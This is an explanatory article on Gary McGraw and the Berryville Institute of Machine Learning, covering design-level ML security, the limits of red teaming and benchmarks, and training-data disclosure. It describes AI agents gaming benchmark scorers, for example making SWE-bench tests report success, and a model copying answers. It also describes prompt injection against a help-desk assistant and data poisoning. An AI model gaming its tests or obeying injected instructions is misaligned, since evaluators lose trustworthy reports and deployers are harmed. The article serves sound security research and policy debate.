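# Gary McGraw and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning on AI risk, red teaming and regulation

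## What do McGraw and BIML mean by building security into machine learning?

Gary McGraw is a computer scientist who helped found software security, the field that studies how to design and write programs that withstand attack. In January 2019 he and three associates set up the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a small non-profit research group in Virginia, to apply the field's methods to machine learning. Machine learning systems get their behaviour from examples instead of step-by-step instructions; the best known are the large language models behind chatbots. BIML's guiding phrase, "building security in", means that engineers should deal with security while they are designing a system, because protection added later does not fix mistakes in the design.

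McGraw started out in AI and moved to security later. As McGraw and Farrow recount in *Interview with Gary McGraw* (2024), he earned a double doctorate in computer science and cognitive science at Indiana University under Douglas Hofstadter. For his thesis he wrote a program that took a few letters in one style and designed the rest of the alphabet to match. His first publication, in 1989, was on a neural network. In 1995 he joined the company that became Cigital, knowing nothing about security by his own account, and worked on a US defence research grant to find a common programming mistake automatically. After writing two books on the security of the Java language, he was puzzled that its designers, who were superb engineers, had still made serious security mistakes. They had had nowhere to learn how to avoid them. He and John Viega wrote *Building Secure Software* in 2001 to fill that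 gap. Cigital grew to about 500 people before Synopsys, a larger software company, bought it in 2016.

McGraw left Synopsys in January 2019 and started BIML the same month, as The Parallax's *Freshly (un)retired, Gary McGraw takes on machine-learning security (Q&A)* reported that June. His colleagues have included Harold Figueroa, who directed machine-intelligence research at a government contractor, Katie McMahon, a former vice-president of the music-recognition company Shazam, and Richie Bonett, an engineer at Verisign. They meet on Fridays to discuss scientific papers, and they release their reports under Creative Commons licences, so anyone may copy and adapt them for free. They study the security of machine learning itself, not the use of machine learning to catch intruders.

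### Bugs, flaws and thirty years of software security

McGraw's case for design rests on a distinction between two kinds of defect, bugs and flaws. A bug is a mistake in the code. The standard example is a buffer overflow, in which a program reserves space for 100 characters, accepts 200, and writes the surplus over neighbouring memory, where an attacker may be able to plant instructions. A flaw is a mistake in the design. In *How to Avoid the Top Ten Software Security Flaws*, McGraw gives "forgot to authenticate user" as the easiest example, meaning that the designers left out the step that checks who is asking. Every line of such a program may do what its programmer intended, so a tool that scans code for known mistakes won't find the flaw. Someone has to review the design to notice the missing step.

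McGraw (2020), in *Expert Insights*, attributes half of software security defects to flaws. That share depends on where one draws the line between flaws and bugs. On the Secure Coding mailing list, one participant objected that "bug" and "flaw" are exact synonyms, and others agreed that architecture shades into code. McGraw granted on the same list that the range is slippery, but he kept the separate word because the field was neglecting architecture and a name for design defects would draw some attention to it. The 50% is best read as a practitioner's estimate of the share of defects that code review does not address.

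BIML uses the order in which the field learned to handle these defects as a guide for AI. BIML's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) traces four stages over 30 years. At first companies relied on penetration testing, in which they authorized people to attack a finished system and then patched whatever the attackers found. McGraw calls this cycle "penetrate and patch" and likens it to a hamster wheel, since nobody was changing how engineers built the software. Code analysis came next, with tools that search source code for bugs before release. The third stage was architectural risk analysis, which many engineers call threat modelling. Analysts look for flaws by going through a design's components one by one and listing what could go wrong within and between them.

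The fourth stage was the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a record of the security activities that companies carry out. Cigital first released it in 2009. McGraw writes on the *Science* page of his website that the ninth edition drew on 120 corporate programmes. It was the last edition he worked on, and he thinks Synopsys continued the project improperly after he left. According to BIML, AI security in 2026 is about where software security was in 1998, with most practitioners still focused on attacks.

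McGraw took part in the history he describes. Cigital published the BSIMM, and he chaired the technical advisory board of Fortify, which sold code-scanning tools. The later stages also added to the earlier ones more than they replaced them. In 2020 McGraw still ranked penetration testing third among seven recommended practices, behind code review and architectural risk analysis. The BSIMM measures effort by counting activities, so a company can use it to see what its peers do, but not how many break-ins those activities prevent.

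### HOW, WHAT and the training data

Machine learning upsets the order of that list, which McGraw explains by distinguishing HOW from WHAT. When programmers know HOW to do something, they write down the steps. When they don't, they often still know WHAT they want and can collect examples of it. McGraw (2023) illustrates this with triangles in *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*. A conventional program could look for three intersecting line segments. The developers of a learning system give it many pictures of triangles and hope that it solves the problem reasonably.

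*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) cites a well-known image classifier that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to detect snow instead. Nobody had attacked it, and its code may have been perfect. The fault was in its training examples, which BIML calls the WHAT pile.

McGraw, Geer and Figueroa (2024) argue in *Why the Data Ocean Is Being Sectioned Off* that after training, the machine in some sense becomes the WHAT (the data it learned from), and that source data matter more than source code. This makes training data a security matter, because anyone who can alter the examples can change the system's behaviour without changing its code. Training also stores traces of the examples inside the model, so someone may be able to extract confidential records just by asking it questions. McGraw and his co-authors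 also want old versions of data to be kept, just as careful software makers keep old versions of their code and tools so that they can rebuild a faulty release and find the cause.

In the second of his two columns in Dark Reading's *Expert Insights*, McGraw wrote that, in his view, 60% or more of the risk in machine learning comes from data. He gave no calculation for that figure, but it shapes his advice. He would start with code review for ordinary software, because every project has code. Since most of what can go wrong in machine learning lies outside the code, he would start there with architectural risk analysis instead.

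The HOW and WHAT scheme fits a classifier of triangles or huskies better than it fits some other systems. Google's translation model, an example in the 2020 report, went through a second stage of reinforcement learning, which uses a score to steer the model's behaviour. Engineers then have to protect the scoring rule as well as the training examples.

### The method, component by component

The 2020 report turns all this into a procedure. The analyst first draws a diagram of the system. In their diagram of a generic machine-learning system, McGraw and colleagues show nine components, with arrows for the flow of information. Four are processes (dataset assembly, the learning algorithm, evaluation and the inference algorithm, which runs the trained model), and the other five are things or collections of things. The analyst then matches the diagram to a real product. The second column below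 follows the report's match with Google's translation system.

| Component | In Google's translation system | Risks listed | An example of a risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data in the world | Wikipedia, news sites, internal Google data | 13 | Sources are unreliable, or an attacker tampers with them |
| Dataset assembly | Sentence pairs in two languages, split into word pieces | 8 | An attacker who knows the filter writes text that passes it |
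| Datasets | Training set and test set | 7 | Poisoning: planted examples change what the system learns |
| Learning algorithm | The networks that encode and decode sentences | 11 | Nobody can reproduce the results, which breeds false confidence |
| Evaluation | Scores on a standard measure of translation quality | 7 | The test data do not resemble real use |
| Inputs | Sentences to translate | 5 | Very small changes to an input produce a wrong answer |
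| Model | Millions of learned numbers | 5 | A reused model contains hidden behaviour |
| Inference algorithm | The public Google Translate service | 5 | Confidence scores help an attacker refine an attack |
| Outputs | Translated sentences | 7 | Someone alters the output on its way to the user |

These add up to 68. The analyst next looks at the whole system, where McGraw and colleagues find ten more risks that arise between components, for a total of 78. One is error propagation, in which a larger system acts on a model's uncertain output as if it were fact. The report lists controls after each component's risks, some for a named risk and some general, such as keeping datasets under version control. It also identifies the ten most important risks. Its second part adapts ten older design principles to machine learning, including least privilege, the rule that each part of a system should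 have only the access it needs.

McGraw and colleagues distinguish risks from attacks. They describe an attack as a coordinated use of several risks, and sort known attacks into six types by whether the attacker manipulates or extracts the data, the input or the model. A risk can exist without an attacker, as the snow detector shows, so BIML avoids the common name "adversarial AI" for its field.

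In January 2024 BIML applied the procedure to large language models in a new report. According to the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *BIML Results*, the report is meant to show how the original 78 risks can be adapted to a particular kind of system, and to describe in detail 81 risks of language models. The main change is in who controls each component. Most companies cannot afford to train such a model, so they build on a foundation model, a large model that one company has trained on very broad data. As McGraw and Farrow describe the redrawn diagram, four of the nine components (dataset assembly, datasets, learning algorithm and evaluation) are inside what BIML calls the black box, where the maker decides on them and outsiders cannot inspect them. BIML assigns 23 of the 81 risks to the black box.

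### A worked example: the help desk

Suppose a company builds a help-desk assistant on a rented model. A customer types a question, the company's software finds relevant passages in its manuals and old support tickets, and the model writes a reply from them. The company cannot see the four black-box components. BIML draws the model and the inference algorithm outside the box, but the company cannot look inside those either, because it rents access over the internet. It can see only its own documents, the inputs and the outputs.

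The company can see its own documents but not the rest of the *raw data*, which the model's maker collected. Old tickets contain addresses and perhaps passwords. If the company trains the model further on them, those details may become part of the model and leak in a reply to a stranger. A safer design keeps the tickets in an ordinary database, strips out personal details, and lets the assistant fetch only records the person asking already has a right to see.

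*Inputs (visible).* A customer can type instructions meant to make the assistant misbehave, for instance by approving a refund. The company could filter such messages, but McGraw and colleagues warn that attackers can target the filters too. It is better to give the assistant no power over refunds. The model may draft a request, but a conventional program checks the order before the company pays.

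Queries also expose data, because each one goes to the model maker's servers. McGraw (2022), in *Expert Insights*, came to think that a system in daily use may expose more data through its queries than through its training. The company can remove names and account numbers before a query leaves its network.

*Outputs (visible).* A confident wrong answer may end up in the company's manuals, where the assistant will find it and repeat it. The design remedy is to label every machine-written text and keep it out of the document store until an employee has checked it.

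*Datasets (hidden).* Somebody may have poisoned the data used to train the rented model. No design decision by the company can remove this risk, because the company can't examine or clean the data. It can question the supplier and build the assistant to allow a switch to another model. In TechTarget's *Security, bias risks inherent in GenAI black box models*, McGraw said that users have little ability to manage such risks.

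The decisions that help most here are old ones from software security, and they work whether or not anyone understands the model. They limit the harm a bad answer can do, but they don't make bad answers less common.

### What a list of risks can do

Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling, reviewed the first report in February 2020 in *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He welcomed it as an important step towards systematic analysis of machine-learning security. He praised its nuanced handling of the design principles and thought the system-wide risks complemented the rest well. He also said it was somewhat unusual to tie threats to the parts of a design.

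Shostack's criticisms concern how teams would use the document. Some entries overlap, and he could not tell which problems belonged under "data confidentiality" and which under "storage". The entries also differ in kind, since some describe what an attacker does, others what might fail, and others the consequences of failure. The system-wide risks come without controls. He also could not tell when a team should use the long list, or whether senior engineers were meant to work through it in a series of meetings. He contrasted it with STRIDE, a mnemonic for six kinds of threat that a team can run through in a session, and judged BIML's work "an analysis, rather than an analytic tool", though one could build a tool around its core. He called these problems challenges rather than fatal flaws, and pointed out that one could test how well the document serves its readers. He suspected that specialists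 in machine-learning security would find it more useful than ordinary engineers would.

The 2020 report also gives no probabilities or costs for the risks it lists, though security engineers usually define a risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its cost. Suppose the help-desk company estimates a 2% yearly chance of a leak from its ticket archive, costing $500,000, and a 50% yearly chance of an embarrassing public answer, costing $4,000. The expected yearly losses are $10,000 and $2,000, so the archive takes priority even though the embarrassing answer is far more likely. BIML's list would have alerted the company to both dangers and shown where in the design to look, but a company that can afford only three controls would need figures from elsewhere to choose them. The number of risks listed doesn't measure danger either, so 81 risks for language models against 78 for machine learning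 in general does not mean that language models are slightly more dangerous.

Most of the evidence that the list is useful in practice comes from McGraw. He reports that Google has applied it in internal analysis, that the US Air Force has drawn on it in research grant solicitations, and that the threat-modelling firm Irius Risk has built it into its product. He also has interests in this market. In *Business*, he lists advisory posts at Starseer, which makes tools for observing the inside of neural networks, and at the encryption firm Vaultree; an investment in the AI data-protection firm Protopia AI; and past advisory roles at Irius Risk and the AI-security firm CalypsoAI.

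## Why does BIML say red teaming and benchmarks cannot show that an AI system is secure?

A company that has worked through BIML's list of risks and changed its design will still want to know whether the resulting system is secure. The AI industry mostly tries to answer this by testing. In red teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and try inputs that might make a model misbehave. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. McGraw has long accepted that tests can reveal problems, but he and BIML deny that a good result shows a system is secure.

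### What a failed attack proves

BIML argues that testers can only try attacks that somebody has thought of. One successful attack is enough to show that a system is insecure, but if every attack fails, the system may be secure or the testers may have missed an attack that a criminal will find later.

A clean result is even weaker evidence of security for language models, because their responses vary. McGraw pointed out in Decipher's *Q&A*, a 2024 interview on a security news site, that entering the same words twice sometimes produces different answers. Dane Sherrets of the security-testing firm HackerOne told CSO Online in *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) that an attack might work one, ten or 90 times in 100.

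If an attack works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, a tester who tries it 100 times has a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of never seeing it work. The tester needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Even then, the tester has learned about one attack under one set of conditions, and very little about a differently worded one. Real attackers also adjust their inputs after seeing what fails, so a low average success rate for attacks is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can achieve.

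BIML adds that security is a property of the whole system. Suppose two companies build help-desk assistants on the same rented model, and only one lets its assistant issue refunds. The model has the same benchmark score in both companies, but an attacker who manipulates it can take money only from the company that allows refunds.

BIML is right that testing cannot prove a system secure. But how much a company can learn from a clean result depends on who did the testing. A month of failed attempts by skilled people who know the design is better evidence than an afternoon with an automated scanner, a distinction McGraw himself drew 20 years ago.

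### The badness-ometer

In *Is Penetration Testing a Good Idea?*, McGraw (2005) advised testers to learn the target's architecture first and, ideally, to use a complete risk analysis to aim at its weakest areas. He considered such tests far better than random ones. He thought less of automated tools, which he called "badness-ometers" in *Software Security*, a blog post with an excerpt from his 2006 book of the same name. These tools can show that software is in trouble, but a good result means only that their tests found nothing.

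McGraw said the tools have "a modicum of value" because a company new to the subject can use one to learn how much trouble it is in and to persuade managers to act. He agreed with a reader who commented that testing can expose problems but cannot certify correctness, and added that knowing you are in "deep trouble" is better than knowing nothing.

McGraw put the idea to a wider audience in a magazine article, *Beyond the Badness-ometer*. In response, the practitioner Nash (2006), in *ddj*, a thread on the Secure Coding mailing list, conceded that penetration testers can never try every attack, but argued that the really good ones keep up with the latest methods and so cover the attacks that matter quite well. McGraw mostly agreed. He wrote that companies can undo any amount of code review and risk analysis with poor decisions about how they install and run the software, and that penetration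 testing is ideal for finding such decisions. But he objected to companies starting with penetration testing.

This older position is more moderate than his later remarks about AI. It includes a clear role for red teaming, in which skilled people attack the installed system after someone has analysed its design.

### The disputes over DEF CON and NIST

In August 2023, the White House backed an event at the Las Vegas hacker conference DEF CON where visitors tried to make chatbots from several large companies misbehave. McGraw was still angry about it in the week of January 24, 2024, when BIML released its report on language models. He told Decipher, for its article *For AI Risk, 'The Real Answer Has to be Regulation'*, that many people in government think "we can red team or pen test our way out of this". He called that idea the dumbest thing he had ever heard and wanted regulation instead.

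McGraw went further in the interview he and Farrow published on March 7, 2024. "You cannot pen test your way to security," he said, adding that security people had known this for years. The DEF CON announcement had made him mad. He wondered whether officials could say such things with a straight face, but thought they probably did not understand the technology.

Officials gave testing a large role. According to CSO Online, President Biden's 2023 executive order defined AI red teaming and required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government before deployment. President Trump later revoked the order. But a government can sponsor an exercise or ask for results because it wants to learn about failures, without believing that a model that passes is secure. McGraw named no official who believed that.

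In the March interview, McGraw made a more specific charge against the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that publishes much of the security guidance companies follow. He said that NIST had been "piling up the attacks" and believed that a system which withstood the known ones could be declared secure. The evidence goes against him. Six weeks earlier, Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024) had quoted both McGraw, on BIML's new report, and Apostol Vassilev, a co-author of NIST's catalogue of attacks. Vassilev said that practically all existing defences were "limited and incomplete", and he expected a cat-and-mouse game between attackers and defenders for some time.

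NIST's next edition of the catalogue is even closer to BIML's view. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) write that a defence's merit depends on how well it performs against unforeseen attacks as well as existing ones, and that many new defences look powerful but quickly fail. They also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of producing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt can trigger it. They conclude that organizations may need measures beyond adversarial testing in high-stakes settings. This edition came out a year after McGraw's charge, so it doesn't prove what NIST's staff believed in early 2024, but together with Vassilev's earlier remarks it makes the charge look mistaken.

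Vassilev and colleagues defend testing for a reason that McGraw's slogan omits. Testers can close off many lines of attack before release, so a successful attack may take more skill or effort than most attackers can manage.

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) has since expressed the limits of testing mathematically by adapting the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that any consistent, finite set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, and that adding those truths as axioms produces a larger set with the same problem. Vassilev treats an AI system's guardrails, the rules and filters meant to block forbidden behaviour, as a finite set of this kind, so some prompt will always get past them. Developers can add a rule against that prompt, but the theorem also applies to the enlarged set.

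The proof doesn't show attackers how to find the prompt. For that reason, in NIST's June 2026 announcement of the proof, Vassilev still recommends constant red teaming, continuous updates to the guardrails, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly. He wants finding a new exploit to cost more than attackers can afford.

McGraw would recognize the constant testing and updating as the endless cycle he calls "penetrate and patch". He and Vassilev agree that testing cannot prove a system secure, and they agree on the advice about limiting damage. They disagree about whether the cycle is worthwhile, which depends on how fast the cost of an attack rises with each round. Neither gives figures for that.

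### "No Security Meter for AI"

BIML turned from red teaming to benchmarks in *No Security Meter for AI*, a paper it released on May 13, 2026. BIML argues that a company could not secure its AI by getting the highest possible score on a security and privacy benchmark, because benchmarks do not work even for properties simpler than security.

One reason is contamination. A published benchmark's questions and answers circulate on the web, where AI companies collect training data, so a later model may score well because it was trained on the answers. Another reason is that benchmarks tend to measure narrow performance instead of capability. BIML reasons that if benchmarks can't measure what a model can do by itself, they will be even worse at measuring security, which emerges from a whole system. It calls today's security benchmarks "Halloween costumes in a security theater".

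BIML also distinguishes a model that performs well on security tasks from a secure model. A model might be good at finding weaknesses in other programs and still reveal customer records to anyone who asks in the right way. McGraw made this point at a meeting of standards-setters near Washington in April 2026 (Goldman, 2026, *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount*).

Benchmarks of hacking skill have trouble measuring even that skill. An AI tester named Slater told Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026) that his company's agents had beaten every public benchmark within four weeks. By the end of 2025, the company considered them "totally saturated" and "useless". Slater sells continuous red teaming, so he benefits if customers distrust fixed tests. He wants new benchmarks with longer attacks in realistic settings, but those would still measure how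 well a model can attack other systems, not how secure the model itself is.

Some benchmarks do measure how well a system resists attack. Vassilev and colleagues list several, including AgentDojo, which tests whether attackers can hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in the data it reads. They say that results in the field routinely cannot be compared, and they want more standard benchmarks to fix this. BIML's objection to testing with known attacks applies to AgentDojo too. But a company choosing between two models would still learn something relevant to security from it, and BIML does not acknowledge this in its summary.

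Instead of a score, BIML recommends cleaning up the WHAT piles, its name for training data, and managing risk through good assurance processes, meaning regular, checkable practices during development. It thinks a measurement effort like the BSIMM will probably work for AI too. A week later, the security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted the paper's summary in *On AI Security* (Schneier, 2026), where he called it a "good report" but added no argument of his own. McGraw has stuck to the position. Purdue University announced that he would give a talk with the paper's title and abstract on November 11, 2026.

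A company that follows this advice and cleans its training data still cannot measure how much safer the model has become, and a company that rents its model cannot clean the data at all. BIML acknowledges the first problem, saying that there will be no security meter whatever anyone does, so people must be extra vigilant.

### Perfect scores without solving a task

The paper's main evidence on benchmarks comes from a team at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the doctoral student Hao Wang, that examined eight benchmarks companies use to rank AI agents. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that the team built an agent to attack the scoring systems instead of doing the tasks. It scored 100% on five benchmarks, about 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, a test of using a desktop computer. In its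 announcement, BIML says the agent got near-perfect scores on all eight, which overstates the OSWorld result.

The team extended the work the same month that BIML's paper appeared. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent through a three-stage audit. It first maps how the benchmark works, including where the scoring program relies on anything the tested agent can influence. It then searches for eight kinds of flaw that the researchers had found in past incidents. Finally, it writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point, using only information and actions available to a model during a real test.

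BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine. It succeeded most often because the agent was poorly separated from the scoring program, or because the scoring program relied on results the agent could alter. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely cited programming benchmark, the agent could make the tests report success regardless of what its code did.

Their repair experiment bears most directly on BIML's case. A second coding agent patched each benchmark, and almost all of the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack attacked again, only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. The remaining benchmarks had risky designs, such as running the agent and the scoring program in the same process. The researchers called these flaws "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone". McGraw has made a similar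 argument about software for over 20 years.

On the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair cut the exploitable share from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on two of them. Repeated attack and patching worked there because the underlying design was sound. Wang and colleagues call the two that reached zero "unhackable", which is the inference BIML warns against, because zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploit.

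The fact that a benchmark can be exploited does not show that any published score is false, but some models have cheated. The same researchers cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose makers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. It had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the project's history. Faults in benchmarks can also lower scores. In a separate study, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) examined 168 benchmarks and found critical problems in more than a quarter of the tasks. When they removed the faulty tasks, average performance on SWE-bench Verified rose by 9.9%.

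All this shows that many current benchmarks are badly built, though good ones may still be possible. These benchmarks also measure ability at tasks rather than security, so BIML's case about security still depends on its argument about whole systems.

### What red teamers claim for their work

Professional red teamers rarely claim that their work proves a system is secure. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft include the lesson that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. The weakness in one product was an outdated video-processing component, an ordinary software problem that no test of the model alone would have found. Bullwinkel and colleagues favour repeated rounds of attack and repair to make attacks more expensive, much as Vassilev does.

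Academic reviewers have been more critical. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and colleagues (2024) compared published exercises and found that the exercises differed in purpose, in what testers examined and in what anyone did with the results. They considered red teaming valuable, but said that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on security theatre. Sven Cattell, who founded DEF CON's AI Village, argued in the conference's *Hackers' Almanack* (2025) that public red teaming cannot work properly while the documentation of what a model is supposed to do remains fragmented. Testers need that documentation to tell a failure from intended behaviour.

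Red teaming had also changed by June 2026. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who started Microsoft's AI red team in 2019, told CSO Online that the team's attack tool broke when GPT-4 arrived and that they had to rethink the job. His team now includes a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist. Sherrets compares the model to a car's engine and urges clients to "red team the entire car", including the databases and payment systems around the model. He cites Air Canada, which ended up in court because its chatbot invented a refund policy, even though nobody had attacked the chatbot.

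This wider practice addresses BIML's complaint that testers look only at the model, but it does not solve the problem of unknown attacks. BIML's warning seems most useful to people who buy AI systems and read their benchmark scores. Quinn reports in *Security Experts Uncover Major Flaws in Hundreds of AI Benchmarks* that researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities examined more than 440 safety benchmarks and found that most relied on vague definitions. The researchers warned that such tests give developers and users a false sense of safety.

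### Looking inside the model

McGraw's thinking has recently moved towards inspecting the model's inner workings. In a 2026 episode of his Silver Bullet Security Podcast, he talked to Tim Schulz, who founded the AI red team at the telephone company Verizon. Schulz recalled a 2024 meeting there about what to do if a model misbehaved. The security staff asked for the detailed logs they would have for any other system, but the machine-learning engineers could offer only records of requests and replies. A red team could therefore show that a model failed, but nobody could trace why.

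McGraw described the underlying problem as a design flaw. Engineers normally keep data separate from instructions, but a language model receives both in a single stream of text. He asked whether this meant that some injection attack, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text, would always work. Schulz was more hopeful. He expected new kinds of attack, but thought current tricks would soon stop working and that attackers would need far more skill. He also said nobody would buy a defence that stopped every injection but added a minute to each request.

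Schulz said that detectors trained on a model's internal activity need few resources and catch some kinds of abuse much better than external guardrails do. McGraw welcomed this but noted that attackers could use the same information about a model's internals to make it behave worse. Both men have a stake in this approach, since Schulz runs Starseer, which makes inspection tools, and McGraw advises the company. Internal detectors also need testing, and they too may miss attacks their designers did not foresee.

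## What does BIML want AI companies to disclose, and whom does it want regulated?

A company that rents a model can use detectors like Schulz's only if the maker lets it see the model's internal activity, and it usually knows even less about the training data. BIML wants governments to change this. In its January 2024 report on language models, it called for regulating the companies that build foundation models, including rules on disclosing what goes into the models. McGraw admitted in his interview with Farrow that people who know him would find this position "a little bit odd", and that such regulation is hard to do right.

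### Decisions that customers inherit

The four components in BIML's black box are dataset assembly, datasets, the learning algorithm and evaluation. McGraw told Decipher that the maker chooses the training set and decides how to divide it and how to judge when training is finished. The maker then sells or rents out the result, and customers take on whatever risks the maker accepted. In the abstract of a 2024 talk, McGraw described the 23 black-box risks among BIML's 81 as "screaming out for regulation".

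McGraw told Farrow that the report has a suggestion for regulators on each of the 23 risks, either for managing the risk or at least for opening the black box. When makers assemble datasets, they scrape so much of the internet that they don't have time to clean it all, so errors and planted text get in. They also break the text into small units called tokens, and how they do this can bias the model. In interviews, McGraw has said he wants to know where the data came from and what the maker did to clean them. The finished datasets are too big for anyone to check, but he told Decipher that the government should at least demand a list of exactly what each company took.

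McGraw wants makers to disclose how they fine-tuned their models. A model first learns to predict the next token, which doesn't require anyone to say which answers are right. In fine-tuning, a later stage, someone has to decide what a good answer looks like, and customers often don't know who decided or by what standard.

Makers may not know the effects of their own choices either. A maker could test whether a choice matters by training two models that differ only in that choice, but McGraw said in 2024 that this was out of the question at over $100 million per model. A maker could therefore disclose every decision and still not know which ones made the model less secure.

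In evaluation, the maker decides which tests the model has to pass. A customer would want to know whether the test questions also appeared in the training data, since that would inflate the scores. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual report that scores developers on how much they disclose, found that companies often leave this out. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was one of the areas where companies disclosed least. Some of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which added new questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But the results give no sign that companies are voluntarily disclosing more.

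BIML also thinks disclosure would help customers choose a supplier. In the report's summary, reproduced by the blogger jmason (2024), BIML says users have no useful metrics for comparing foundation models and little data on which model suits which job. BIML wants rules on how companies build the models and, "most importantly, out of what".

### A food label for training data

McGraw compares the disclosure he wants to the label on a can of food. An AI company would list what it put into its model and how it fine-tuned the model. Customers could then ask why the ingredients include Reddit or, worse, the anonymous message board 4chan.

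Such a label would be useful to the help-desk company from the earlier example. Suppose researchers discover that someone has planted false passages in a popular collection of web text. If the label lists the collection and its version, the company can find out the same day whether its rented model is affected. Without a label, it has to ask the supplier and trust the answer. Security teams already use inventories of software components in this way.

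The comparison with food fails in two ways. A food label lists substances whose effects are fairly well understood, whereas nobody can say how much harm a given quantity of 4chan text does to a model. McGraw himself asks what "clean" data would mean. A training-data label also can't show what is wrong with an ingredient. It would list "Wikipedia" whether or not someone had tampered with the articles before the model's maker copied them.

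Farrow suggested to McGraw that labelling the data wouldn't help anyone understand how a model works. McGraw agreed that it wouldn't explain the model, but said it would give some idea of "what the machine became", which is better than nothing. McGraw and colleagues go further in their *Lawfare* article, saying that the individual numbers inside such a model have an effect but no meaning. In its press release *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models* (2024), BIML asks for transparency about how companies build the models, what data they use, and how the models work. Companies could meet the first two demands now, but they can't fully meet the third because, by McGraw's own account, nobody knows how the models work.

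Even a complete label might change little. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) cites an argument by Guha and colleagues that disclosure rules can be easy to adopt without giving consumers any protection they can act on. The help-desk company could act on a label only if it could switch to a supplier with a better one.

Makers object to detailed disclosure because they regard their choice and mixture of data as a trade secret from which a competitor could learn a good deal. xAI, which makes the Grok models, used this argument when it sued California in December 2025 over the state's training-data law. A list of sources would also show authors and publishers whom to sue, which benefits authors but gives makers a strong reason to keep their lists vague.

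One compromise is to show the details only to auditors. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) concludes that auditors can examine a system much more thoroughly with access to its internals, training data and documentation than by querying it, and discusses technical, physical and legal safeguards for such audits. Limiting disclosure to auditors would protect most trade secrets, but customers would have to rely on the auditor's judgement and would still lack the list of ingredients that McGraw wants them to have.

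### Makers first, users second

BIML wants regulators to address foundation models first and "only then" what customers do with them. Dark Reading quotes the report as calling it "folly" to control the use of language models without controlling their design. A model maker's decision about data affects every product that other companies build on the model, and those companies can't reverse it. A law that held the help-desk company responsible for poisoned training data would require the company to control data it can't see.

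Others would focus on applications. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay published by the AI teaching group fast.ai, argues that rules on applications focus on real harms and can make the people most responsible directly liable. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) shares BIML's concern that outsiders can't see inside the foundation model, but accepts this limit and proposes that auditors concentrate on what they can observe and control. They would first test the model's general behaviour from outside, then examine the finished application with knowledge of its users, its business setting and the institution's rules.

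BIML's view that security is a property of the whole system gives some support to this approach, because a rule for makers would treat a help desk that lets its assistant issue refunds the same as one that doesn't. BIML's order makes sense for the 23 risks that only makers can reduce. It is less convincing for the other 58, some of which depend on what the customer connects the model to. Both camps support disclosure rules, which the fast.ai essay favors so that users have the information they need.

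Models with published weights are a harder case. The weights are the numbers a model has learned, and anyone who has them can run and study the model. Meta released the weights of its Llama models but not the training data, so most of BIML's black box stayed hidden. Rules for makers would cover such releases too. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, warned the US government against broad regulation of open models based on speculative risks, arguing that it could undermine democratic values (CDT 2024). That argument applies more to limits on releasing models than to requiring a label. A developer that gives away its weights has less to hide from competitors, but it still has to worry about copyright claims.

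BIML also writes that makers "should be held accountable for the risks they have brought into the world". That could mean fines, audits or lawsuits. Ramakrishnan argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that in the United States the building and release of these models is governed largely by the common law of torts, under which injured people sue for damages. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that this demands little of makers, because the injured person has to prove that the company neglected a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. A company that has done the standard fine-tuning, red teaming and evaluation is unlikely to be liable if someone then misuses the model.

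So red teaming can still help a model's maker in court, even though BIML says it cannot show that the model is secure. The magazine proposes making AI companies pay for the harm they cause. Ramakrishnan defends the existing standard, negligence, with reservations, because it is general and flexible. Courts applying it might one day expect makers to keep good records of their training data. Plaintiffs would still need enough evidence to bring a case, which is difficult to get when they don't know what the maker did.

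### Data feudalism

BIML's other reason for regulating makers is economic. McGraw, Figueroa and Dan Geer, a veteran security specialist, use "data feudalism" to describe how a few large companies are closing off data that anyone could once collect. They compare the early internet to a wilderness and the companies to settlers with barbed wire.

The process they describe begins with the discovery that models improve with more data. The first companies scraped whatever they could reach and shared large collections freely. ChatGPT's popularity then showed how valuable the data were. Platforms such as X restricted access, and publishers such as the *New York Times* demanded payment, even for articles that had already been used to train models. A new company now has to buy data that its older rivals took for free. Its scrapes will also contain a lot of machine-written text. The authors think only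 collections made by 2021 avoid this problem, so those collections become more valuable over time.

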